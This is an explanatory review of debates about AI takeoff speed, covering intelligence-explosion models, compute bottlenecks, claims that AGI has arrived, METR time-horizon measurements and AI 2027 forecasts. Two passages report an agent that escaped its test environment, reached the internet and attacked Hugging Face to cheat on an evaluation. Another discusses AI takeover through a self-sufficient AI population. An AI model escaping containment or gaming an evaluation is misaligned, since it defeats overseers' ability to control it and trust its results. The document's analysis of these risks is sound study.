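| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition, with corrections | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| AI efficiency, four estimates pooled | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Only the language-model estimate has a range that lies wholly above 1.

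Davidson and Houlden also estimated how large an explosion might be. They imagined an AI company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but they expected software progress to speed up only about eightfold at first, with a range from 2 to 32. They thought there was about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten years would. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They thought that fitting thirty years of progress into one would take a completely new approach to AI.

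### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Better planning would get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point. Later discoveries may also need more experiments than earlier ones.

How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between labour and, here, computing power. Above 1, the two are good substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are. At exactly 1, there is no such limit, but each additional researcher contributes less than the one before.

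Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates these ceilings assuming that labour and computing power start out equally important. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could only double the present speed of software progress. The limit rises to about six times the present speed at an elasticity of about 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing, and to about thirty times at 0.83. Epoch AI used the manufacturing figure to argue that an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient.

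Forethought gave several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. The estimates also measure only the effect of more workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster too. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that making everyone at an AI company as good as its best employee would speed up progress sixfold. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments of any given size.

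A sceptic might object that the useful experiments are those close in scale to the largest AI systems, which keep growing. Forethought pointed out that the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of chips over the previous ten years, so the world had enough chips for fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, though rapid hiring over the same years could have hidden a weaker limit. Forethought concluded that the elasticity was probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the shortage would hardly matter early in an explosion but might stop it later. Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

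Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers in AI research. They gathered figures on wages, staff, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies use much more computing power per employee as it gets cheaper relative to wages, computing power and employees are good substitutes. The elasticity was 2.58 by this test, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. When they assumed instead that research depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

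These results point in opposite directions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of that used in training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, every company runs the same number of large experiments each year, so the near-zero estimate may reflect the assumption more than the companies' behavior.

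Limited computing power could prevent an explosion even with an elasticity of exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers the case where computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26 percent. The effective value of *r* drops to about a third of what it would otherwise be, which puts it below 1. Davidson and Houlden had cut their estimate by only a quarter to account for computing power no longer growing. Tadepalli left the problem out by counting only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run experiments. More analysis of old data is unlikely to settle this. The same paper proposes testing it directly, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve.

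### The slower loop through factories, robots and energy

Automated researchers might also run short of data. Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming suits it unusually well because the code is itself a written record of the work. AI companies have plenty of commentary on closing a business deal or choosing the best drone for a war, but few records of anyone doing either. AIs confined to a data centre could therefore raise their test scores without becoming much better at such tasks. To improve, they would need to work for real customers, and the pace of the economy would limit how fast they learned.

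Forethought replied that AIs could invent an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and that such an algorithm would very likely work on real tasks too. Reed answered that learning from fewer examples doesn't help when there are no examples to learn from. Reed's objection is weaker for AI research, which is largely programming, than for other work. If Reed is right, a software intelligence explosion could produce superhuman AI researchers well before it produced superintelligence.

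AI might also speed up its own development by expanding its hardware. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots produce more of them. The returns to hardware research have been high. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that the cost of computation has halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, or five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. These figures are probably too high because they include savings that came from manufacturing experience and larger factories, but they are well above most estimates for software.

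Hardware has to be physically built, however, which takes time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the problem to giving the ancient Romans the plans for a stealth bomber. Even if they understood the plans perfectly, they would first have to build up coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries. Existing factories would have to build the first robots, which weakens the usual reply that a superintelligence could design robots to build the new factories.

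*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that an explosion of new technology will cause an "industrial explosion", meaning a rapid and sustained rise in industry's growth rate. It says extra AI research might take a few years to lead to new technology, but notes that a fixed lag would only delay the acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, based the distinction between fast and slow takeoff on these loops. She supposed that AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, then asked how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. In her fast takeoff, the software loop produces vastly superhuman AI within months while physical technology barely changes. Centuries of inventions then arrive in months, weeks or even days. In her slow takeoff, progress accelerates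 only once machines have also taken over the physical work behind AI, from making chips to supplying power, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics of the risks expect neither, and think automated science would speed up research modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

Cotra expects the slower loop to visibly affect physical industry before AI can do all of a scientist's work. The faster software loop could run entirely inside a few companies' data centres, so the absence of a boom in robots and factories would be evidence against the slower loop but almost no evidence about the faster one.

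## 2023 to early 2026: gradual progress, and claims that AGI had already arrived

Models of AI improving itself depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, so many people judged takeoff speed from what AI was already doing. Some noted that AI had improved steadily and brought in more revenue each year, and inferred that takeoff would be slow. Others said that AGI already existed. If they were right, the world had passed the starting point of takeoff without an intelligence explosion, which would also make takeoff look slow.

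### Christiano's argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano suggested that the two sides of the takeoff debate disagree about how much AI will earn before it can double world output every year. On the slow view, general AI systems will bring in tens of trillions of dollars a year before then, so automating the rest of the economy would look like a continuation of the trend. On the fast view they will bring in less, though Christiano wasn't sure how much less. He gave a range from $10 million a year, roughly the "ten people in a basement" scenario, to $10 trillion, just short of the slow view.

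That range covers six powers of ten. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI's earnings before takeoff are equally likely to peak in any of the six. Christiano guessed that large general-purpose deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Growth from $10 million to $1 billion spans two of the six powers of ten, so this person would have given AI a two-thirds chance of earning that much before takeoff. Someone who expects a slow takeoff would have been certain of it. The odds on a slow takeoff should therefore rise by a factor of 3/2.

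| Annual AI revenue reached | Share of the fast view's range ruled out | Factor in favour of slow takeoff | New probability of slow takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, and thought the technology of 2023 could eventually earn between $10 billion and $100 billion a year without further improvement. AI revenue has since far exceeded $10 billion. He later accepted that the range might extend to $100 trillion. If the range spans seven powers of ten instead of six, reaching $1 billion favours slow takeoff by a factor of 1.4, so the choice of upper limit matters little.

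This kind of evidence can favour only one side until the very end. Christiano admitted this and compared the situation to two people predicting the end of the world. Alice says it will end at one o'clock, and Bob says it could end at any moment between noon and one. Each quiet minute before one o'clock makes Bob's view less likely but can't count against Alice's.

### Replies from people who expected a fast takeoff

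Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that he had never held the prior Christiano gave him. By a fast takeoff he meant less than two years between people widely understanding how to build AGI and the explosion. He didn't think large language models were early versions of AGI, so his view of takeoff implied nothing about how much they would earn. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast of some value between a femtosecond and the lifetime of the universe, then mark it down once the half-life is measured.

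Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed can't leave this open. If AI systems short of AGI transform the world first, then takeoff has been slow, whatever AGI does later. So anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is predicting that weaker systems won't have that much effect. They might be unsure only about impacts between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case earnings below $1 trillion would not be evidence. But Christiano asked what principle would allow an impact of $1 trillion but rule out one of $10 trillion.

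Byrnes expected AI short of AGI to level off at about the importance of the internet, the car or the printing press. He also gave a good reason to discount the early part of Christiano's range. The translation industry was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad machine translation since the 1990s, so it had been obvious for decades that software well short of AGI could earn more than $1 billion. If someone had put only 5 percent of their probability below $1 billion, seeing AI pass that mark should raise their odds on a slow takeoff by a factor of about 1.05, compared with Christiano's 1.5. The size of Christiano's update comes almost entirely from the assumption that the probability was evenly spread.

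Christiano had not found these developments so obvious, and hadn't been sure that a system trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. He thought that rapid growth in revenue and investment was almost certain if large deep learning systems were going to transform the world, and about 25 percent likely if they weren't, so seeing that growth should multiply the odds of transformation by about four. He had gone from a 25 to a 50 percent chance that scaling up deep learning would lead to transformation soon. That is a substantial change, but it mostly concerns timelines, because a person could become certain that deep learning will transform the world and still not know whether the last stage will take ten years or ten weeks.

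Another participant took a position between them. This commenter thought developments so far had not refuted the most extreme version of fast takeoff, in which AI goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. But that version had predicted almost nothing about earlier investment, while the gradual view had predicted a lot of it. Since the investment came, the commenter thought people should move somewhat towards the gradual view, though not far.

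Byrnes still expected a sudden change because he thought general intelligence was mainly the ability to work out problems one doesn't already know how to solve. He thought the language models of 2023 mostly recombined concepts that people had already invented. He expected some later system to invent new concepts, notice contradictions among its beliefs and fix them permanently, and keep doing so without going wrong. He thought such a system could become radically superhuman within a couple of years of people learning how to build it. He expected that language models would probably plateau as assistants to clever people, but said he could be wrong.

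A third commenter imagined a language model starting runaway self-improvement on its own. It might search the neuroscience literature for useful algorithms and add them to its design, with each improvement making the next easier to find, and advance rapidly over a few days. The commenter thought a future GPT-5 might plausibly have the skill to begin this process. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and no such runaway improvement followed.

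### Waiting for AI to automate AI research

Some people who expect a fast takeoff think the smoothness of recent progress is irrelevant. One of them wrote that nobody had expected fast, discontinuous progress until AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself. This commenter admitted that the smoothness had been mildly surprising, but offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's growth test would not indicate a slow takeoff. Developers were scaling up AI much faster than AI was producing economic value, and the commenter expected automated research to widen that gap.

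An opponent answered that AI was already doing AI research, citing AI-designed chips, AI-written code and model-generated training data. The first commenter thought this amounted to very little, because the chip results looked exaggerated and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of its share of the research. The opponent couldn't imagine a "magical threshold" between automating 99.99 percent of the work and automating all of it, and guessed that the current figure was closer to 20 percent than 1 percent.

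Davidson's formula for partial automation suggests that both were partly right. On its lower estimate, and if AI has enough chips to keep up with its share of the work, research runs at ten times its original speed at 90 percent automation, a hundred times at 99 percent and ten thousand times at 99.99 percent. Almost all of the acceleration comes in the last few percent. Progress could therefore look uneventful for years and then become very fast, even if AI's share of the work grew steadily throughout.

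The speed of takeoff depends on how long the last few percent of tasks take to automate. If AI finds those tasks unusually hard, as it might with deciding which questions are worth asking, a company might stay at 90 percent automation for years. The record up to 2025 contains almost no evidence about this.

### Whether takeoff has begun

Yudkowsky wrote in an older essay that the difference between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the whole range of possible minds. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, took this to mean that AI would go from one level to the other very quickly, and thought the previous eight years had shown that prediction to be badly wrong. A reader objected that the essay was about the size of the gap, not how long AI would take to cross it, and Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky replied that Shlegeris had read him correctly the first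 time, and that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

This concession is important because it comes from the best-known advocate of fast takeoff. But it covers years when people did most of the work of improving AI, and the main dispute is about what happens when AI does that work.

The same reader asked whether anyone had yet seen evidence about takeoff itself. By Christiano's growth test, takeoff had not started, because AI had had no discernible effect on world output. Another participant disagreed, arguing that earlier writers had oversimplified by imagining that AI would reach human level in everything at about the same time. Progress had instead been uneven, producing programs that fell short of AGI but had abilities most people once thought would require it. Those programs were already making programmers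 and mathematicians more productive, so this participant thought takeoff had begun, though under unexpected conditions.

The first reader answered that Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform the economy first, which plainly hadn't happened. So anyone who thought that takeoff had begun, or that AGI was only a year or two away, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The reader didn't think that takeoff had begun or that AGI was that close.

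The arithmetic of the growth test supports this. If world growth jumped to 19 percent at the start of 2027 and stayed there, output would complete a four-year doubling at the end of 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence to start doubling the economy every year before then must expect a fast takeoff by this test, unless growth rises even more sharply first. Another commenter accepted this implication and didn't expect world growth to reach even 25 percent a year before AI was far beyond human ability, assuming that AGI came soon, that software alone could drive an explosion, and that nobody deliberately slowed down.

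Ordinary economic growth is therefore consistent both with powerful AI being far off and with it being close and arriving abruptly. It is evidence only against powerful AI arriving soon with a long, visible boom beforehand.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). Altman thought humanity was close to building superintelligence, but remarked that life was much less weird than one would expect. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was yet rewriting its own code without human help. He expected the takeoff to follow "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

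An exponential curve looks like that from every point along it, so it has no natural beginning. By Altman's description, takeoff could just as well have started in 2020. He also suggested that AI might allow a decade of research in a year, or even a month. If that happened, progress would be much faster than the earlier exponential trend, and it might not feel gentle to people living through it.

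Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*), and claims that AGI had arrived became common afterwards. The policy analyst Dean Ball soon said that Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is more specific than "generally smarter than humans".

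Sequoia Capital's *2026*, an essay the venture capital firm published that January, said AGI had already arrived, but used a much looser definition: "the ability to figure things out". Its main example was a founder who asks an AI agent to find someone to run the company's relations with software developers. The agent tries job titles, finds that they don't show who is any good, switches to conference talks and social media, and returns after 31 minutes with one strong candidate and a draft email. Sequoia thought agents at the time could work reliably for about half an hour, and expected them to manage a full day's worth of expert work by 2028.

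The most careful case appeared in the journal *Nature* in February 2026. Three of its four authors, as listed by one philosophy website, worked at the University of California San Diego, and they came from philosophy, linguistics and computer science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argued that people demand more of machines than of one another. No individual person knows everything or can do every kind of mental work, so an AI shouldn't have to either. Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they used:

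- At the lowest level, a system can hold an adequate conversation. Other San Diego researchers had found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time.
- At the expert level, it wins olympiad gold medals and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever do.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the leading language models had reached the first two, and that this was enough to count as AGI. They accepted that the models didn't set their own goals, but argued that an oracle that answered every question correctly would still be intelligent, even if it answered only when asked.

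Philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that good answers alone can't establish intelligence, because a big enough table of stored answers could produce them too. Will Conner thought a general intelligence might have to form and pursue new goals in new situations, and complained that the *Nature* article had dismissed this in a few lines. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, but called it human-centred bias to count tasks that need a body.

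Conner's objection matters for takeoff because an oracle that only answers questions leaves people to choose the questions, run the experiments and decide what to try next. An AI can therefore pass the test of Chen and colleagues while people still do the slowest parts of AI research. Their standard is also far below Good's ultraintelligent machine, which had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Maudlin's objection doesn't matter for takeoff, because a lookup table that somehow contained the next ten years of AI research would speed up AI development just as much as a genius would.

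Later that month *AGI is Here*, a post on LessWrong, argued that AGI had arrived, based on its author's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both released on 5 February. He wrote that in 2018 he would have expected AGI to reason about new problems, make original plans, achieve goals and attempt most human tasks. He thought the new models met the first three criteria and came close enough on the fourth to count as "minimum viable AGI". One commenter replied that they still performed badly outside programming and mathematics. Another listed tougher thresholds, including being good enough for an AI company to hire as a junior researcher, and doubted that a system that needed help after about twelve hours' worth of human work was near any of them. When pressed, the author said he was "freaking out" and had not been trying to give a rigorous argument.

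More prominent people made the claim later in 2026. In July, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk agreed. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) connects their remarks to an incident the week before. An agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, pointed out that the agent was still pursuing a task people had given it and OpenAI could still shut it down.

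In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. It compares their claims with results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar environment. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

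This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only recombine what they have read, and it comes close to the skill that Byrnes considered decisive in 2023. But it doesn't show whether a system can keep learning for months. Specialists quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) were unconvinced by OpenAI's announcement. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thought the meaning of "AGI" had shifted since the time when only technical papers used the term.

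### Cotra's stricter milestone

Cotra was among those who rejected Ball's claim. She wrote in early 2026 that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine profitably, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and remembering things over long projects. But she didn't think the label was worth much argument. She thought the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down", so she proposed a milestone that would be harder to dilute.

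Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep running and making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs would have to use robots to maintain power stations and data centres. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build new power plants, and eventually find replacements for whatever ran short. The milestone depends on what people have built and handed over as well as on what AI can do, since an AI with the skills to operate a power station couldn't do so unless someone had given it the robots.

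Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not to happen within ten. She expected many people who say AGI already exists to find that forecast absurd, which she saw as the advantage of her definition. Two people can agree that AGI is here without discovering that one expects better office software and the other expects machines to replace the entire industrial economy by 2036.

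Cotra chose the milestone because she was interested in whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own hardware would soon stop working. The milestone is less useful for measuring takeoff speed, because much of the acceleration might be over by the time AI reached it. She expected that a self-sufficient AI population could quickly train much more capable successors.

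### When the clock starts

These definitions put the start of takeoff at very different times, and the conclusion about speed changes with them.

| What starts the clock | Has it happened by December 2026? | What the time since then implies |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can figure things out (Sequoia Capital) | Yes, around the end of 2025 | No fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense |
| Expert performance across many fields (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, by February 2026 | No fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense |
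| AI that does all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers (Cotra) | No | Nothing yet |
| A self-sufficient AI population (Cotra) | No | Nothing yet |

If Ball was right that AGI arrived with Opus 4.5, the year since then rules out a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, and even one lasting a few months, but not a moderate one.

This is weaker evidence about what comes next than it seems. If superintelligence arrived in March 2027 after three weeks of runaway self-improvement, a takeoff that began in November 2025 would have lasted sixteen months. Bostrom would class it as moderate, yet governments would have had only three weeks to respond to the runaway phase, which is the dangerous part. His argument for a fast takeoff also relied on crossover, the point at which AI does most of the work of improving itself. Opus 4.5 had not reached that point, so the quiet year that followed doesn't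 show how fast progress would be after crossover.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI mediocre at improving AI might come only a month, or an hour, before an excellent one. If the coding agents of late 2025 were at least mediocre at AI research, the gap has already lasted more than a year, which counts against his claim. Someone defending Yudkowsky could answer that the agents were not even mediocre, because they did pieces of research under human direction and could not have run the whole research loop alone. That defence is reasonable, but it implies that AGI had not arrived in any sense that matters for takeoff.

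If AGI means AI that can do virtually all cognitive work, it hasn't arrived, so we haven't yet seen how fast progress would be after it. Using the steady progress of recent years as evidence about that stage requires a further argument that the trend will continue once AI takes over the research.

People can easily switch between the two meanings, using the weak definition to show that AGI has arrived and then the strong one to conclude that the most dangerous transition has turned out to be harmless. Cotra noticed a related effect in forecasts, where people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a mild version of it, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Two forecasters could both expect superintelligence in 2031 and agree about everything that will happen before then, but define AGI differently. If one says AGI came in 2025 and the other says it will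 come in 2030, the first will predict a six-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff.

### Why agreement about AGI dates can mislead

The opposite also happens, and Cotra considered it more important. Ten years earlier, people worried about AI had argued with sceptics about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. By February 2026 even relative sceptics expected it within five or ten years, and one of them, Ball, thought it had arrived two months earlier. Yet the two groups still disagreed as much as ever about how dangerous AI was and what to do about it. Cotra concluded that the dispute about timelines had become a dispute about takeoff speed. Many sceptics now expected AGI very soon but thought it would take much longer to affect the physical world.

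Her three scenarios for technology after science is automated show how much this matters. In the fast scenario, a country that gets AGI six months before its rivals might gain weapons centuries ahead of theirs, and could probably impose its will on everyone. In the slow scenario, the same lead would be worth much less at first. With no takeoff, AGI might only keep growth in the richest economies at about 2 percent a year for longer, or add half a percentage point to it.

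The case for slowing AI down also depends on how much change AI will bring. If technology is about to advance by a century every year or so, a delay could give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200. But delaying AI would mostly mean going without useful products if it will only add half a percentage point to growth. All three groups would appear to agree in a survey that asked only when AGI will arrive.

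### Whether declaring AGI changes anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the effects of AI on society, took the argument about definitions further. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, they said that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event", meaning that it would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans.

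They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and affected the world at once. They argued that people could doubt whether AGI had arrived, and that its effects would take time. A definition based on AI's effects, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, depends on conditions in the world as well as on the system, and nobody can check it until businesses have spent years adopting the technology. To apply a definition based on human-like understanding, researchers would need to know more about a system's inner workings than they do. Benchmarks are easy to check, but developers can train systems to pass them without making the systems useful.

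Their main economic argument is that after something is invented, companies still have to design products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to change laws. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 percent a year, and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. In their view, making discoveries easier to produce wouldn't help much either, because producing findings isn't what holds science back. Their position is close to Cotra's third picture, in which there is no takeoff.

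On safety, *AGI is not a milestone* separates capability, or what an AI can do, from power, or what people let it do. A system might have the skill to run a company, but it can't do so unless someone gives it access to the accounts. People can therefore remain in control at any level of capability if they limit that access. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a problem for this argument because the agent gained internet access that its test environment was supposed to block. Limits on access only work if people can enforce them, which may become harder as systems become more capable.

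Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025. Microsoft kept special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Both companies have reasons to care about the label because a great deal of money could depend on it, but this isn't evidence of how fast AI will improve.

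People may need to take precautions even if AGI has no clear starting point. One commenter on *AGI is Here* borrowed a comparison from the philosopher Toby Ord, of hikers climbing into a cloud. The hikers can't say exactly when they entered it, and it doesn't matter, except that at some point they should rope themselves together. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people should watch for the actual danger. They accept that they may be wrong about recursive self-improvement, and they support early warning systems for it. A company could build AGI by some definition while its AI remained far from improving itself, or its AI could get close to improving itself without meeting that definition.

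## 2025 to autumn 2026: forecasts compared with measured capabilities

In April 2025, five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how takeoff might happen, with dates and numbers that could later be checked. In it, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. The agents of 2025 are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4, AI takes over all programming at the company early in 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year. A takeoff of that length is moderate by Bostrom's definition and fast by most later definitions.

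In November 2025 the forecasters added a note clarifying that when they published the story, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, give no other year more than 15 percent, and still think AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2028. If 2027 passes without AGI, the forecasters will have missed their most likely year, but that won't be enough to refute their forecast.

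### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasts like this one depend heavily on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives human experts and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns the results into one number. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts. Each AI agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

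The curve gives an agent with horizon *h* odds of success of (*h*/*t*)ᵇ on a task that takes people a time *t*, where *b* sets how steeply performance falls as tasks get longer. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that METR had measured the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points imply a *b* of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 94 percent chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26 percent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

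The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times have little background on them. Two hours is therefore how long a new employee or a freelancer would need, and someone who already knew the project might need less. Agents' results are also uneven across tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

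When METR introduced the method in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Later estimates showed faster growth. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it was about 3.6 months by November 2026, or tenfold growth a year.

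The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR overestimated every human time by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long but would still double at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors of this kind could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test one other possible bias. If METR's best human testers did the hardest tasks, those tasks would look easier than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

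Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The easier gains below 30 minutes can't explain the rapid growth since the spring of 2025, because OpenAI's o3 had already passed an hour and a half by then.

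METR's larger difficulty is that it keeps running out of long tasks. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), people could do most of the tasks behind the original estimates in eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models on it, and most results fell within the earlier margins of error. By February, new models were already close to the new set's limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When an agent completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

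### Forecasts lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026

GPT-5 fell short of what several forecasters had thought possible. A reader replying to tdo pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027* reached an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes. Greenblatt had thought 50 percent horizons might reach eight hours by August. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 to 15 percent, and by the start of 2033 from about 50 to 45 percent. He suspected that the faster growth of 2025 was a one-time jump that came with o3, and expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years.

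Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. Combining its numerical predictions by category, it found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A plain average of the 15 predictions gave 75 percent, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the group considered a less direct sign of progress than what AI could do. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. One exception was the fictional company OpenBrain's lead over its competitors, which *AI 2027* put at three to nine months. The group estimated that the best real American company was at most two months ahead.

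If progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation applies the same slowdown to the takeoff as to the years before it, even though AI would be doing much of the research by then.

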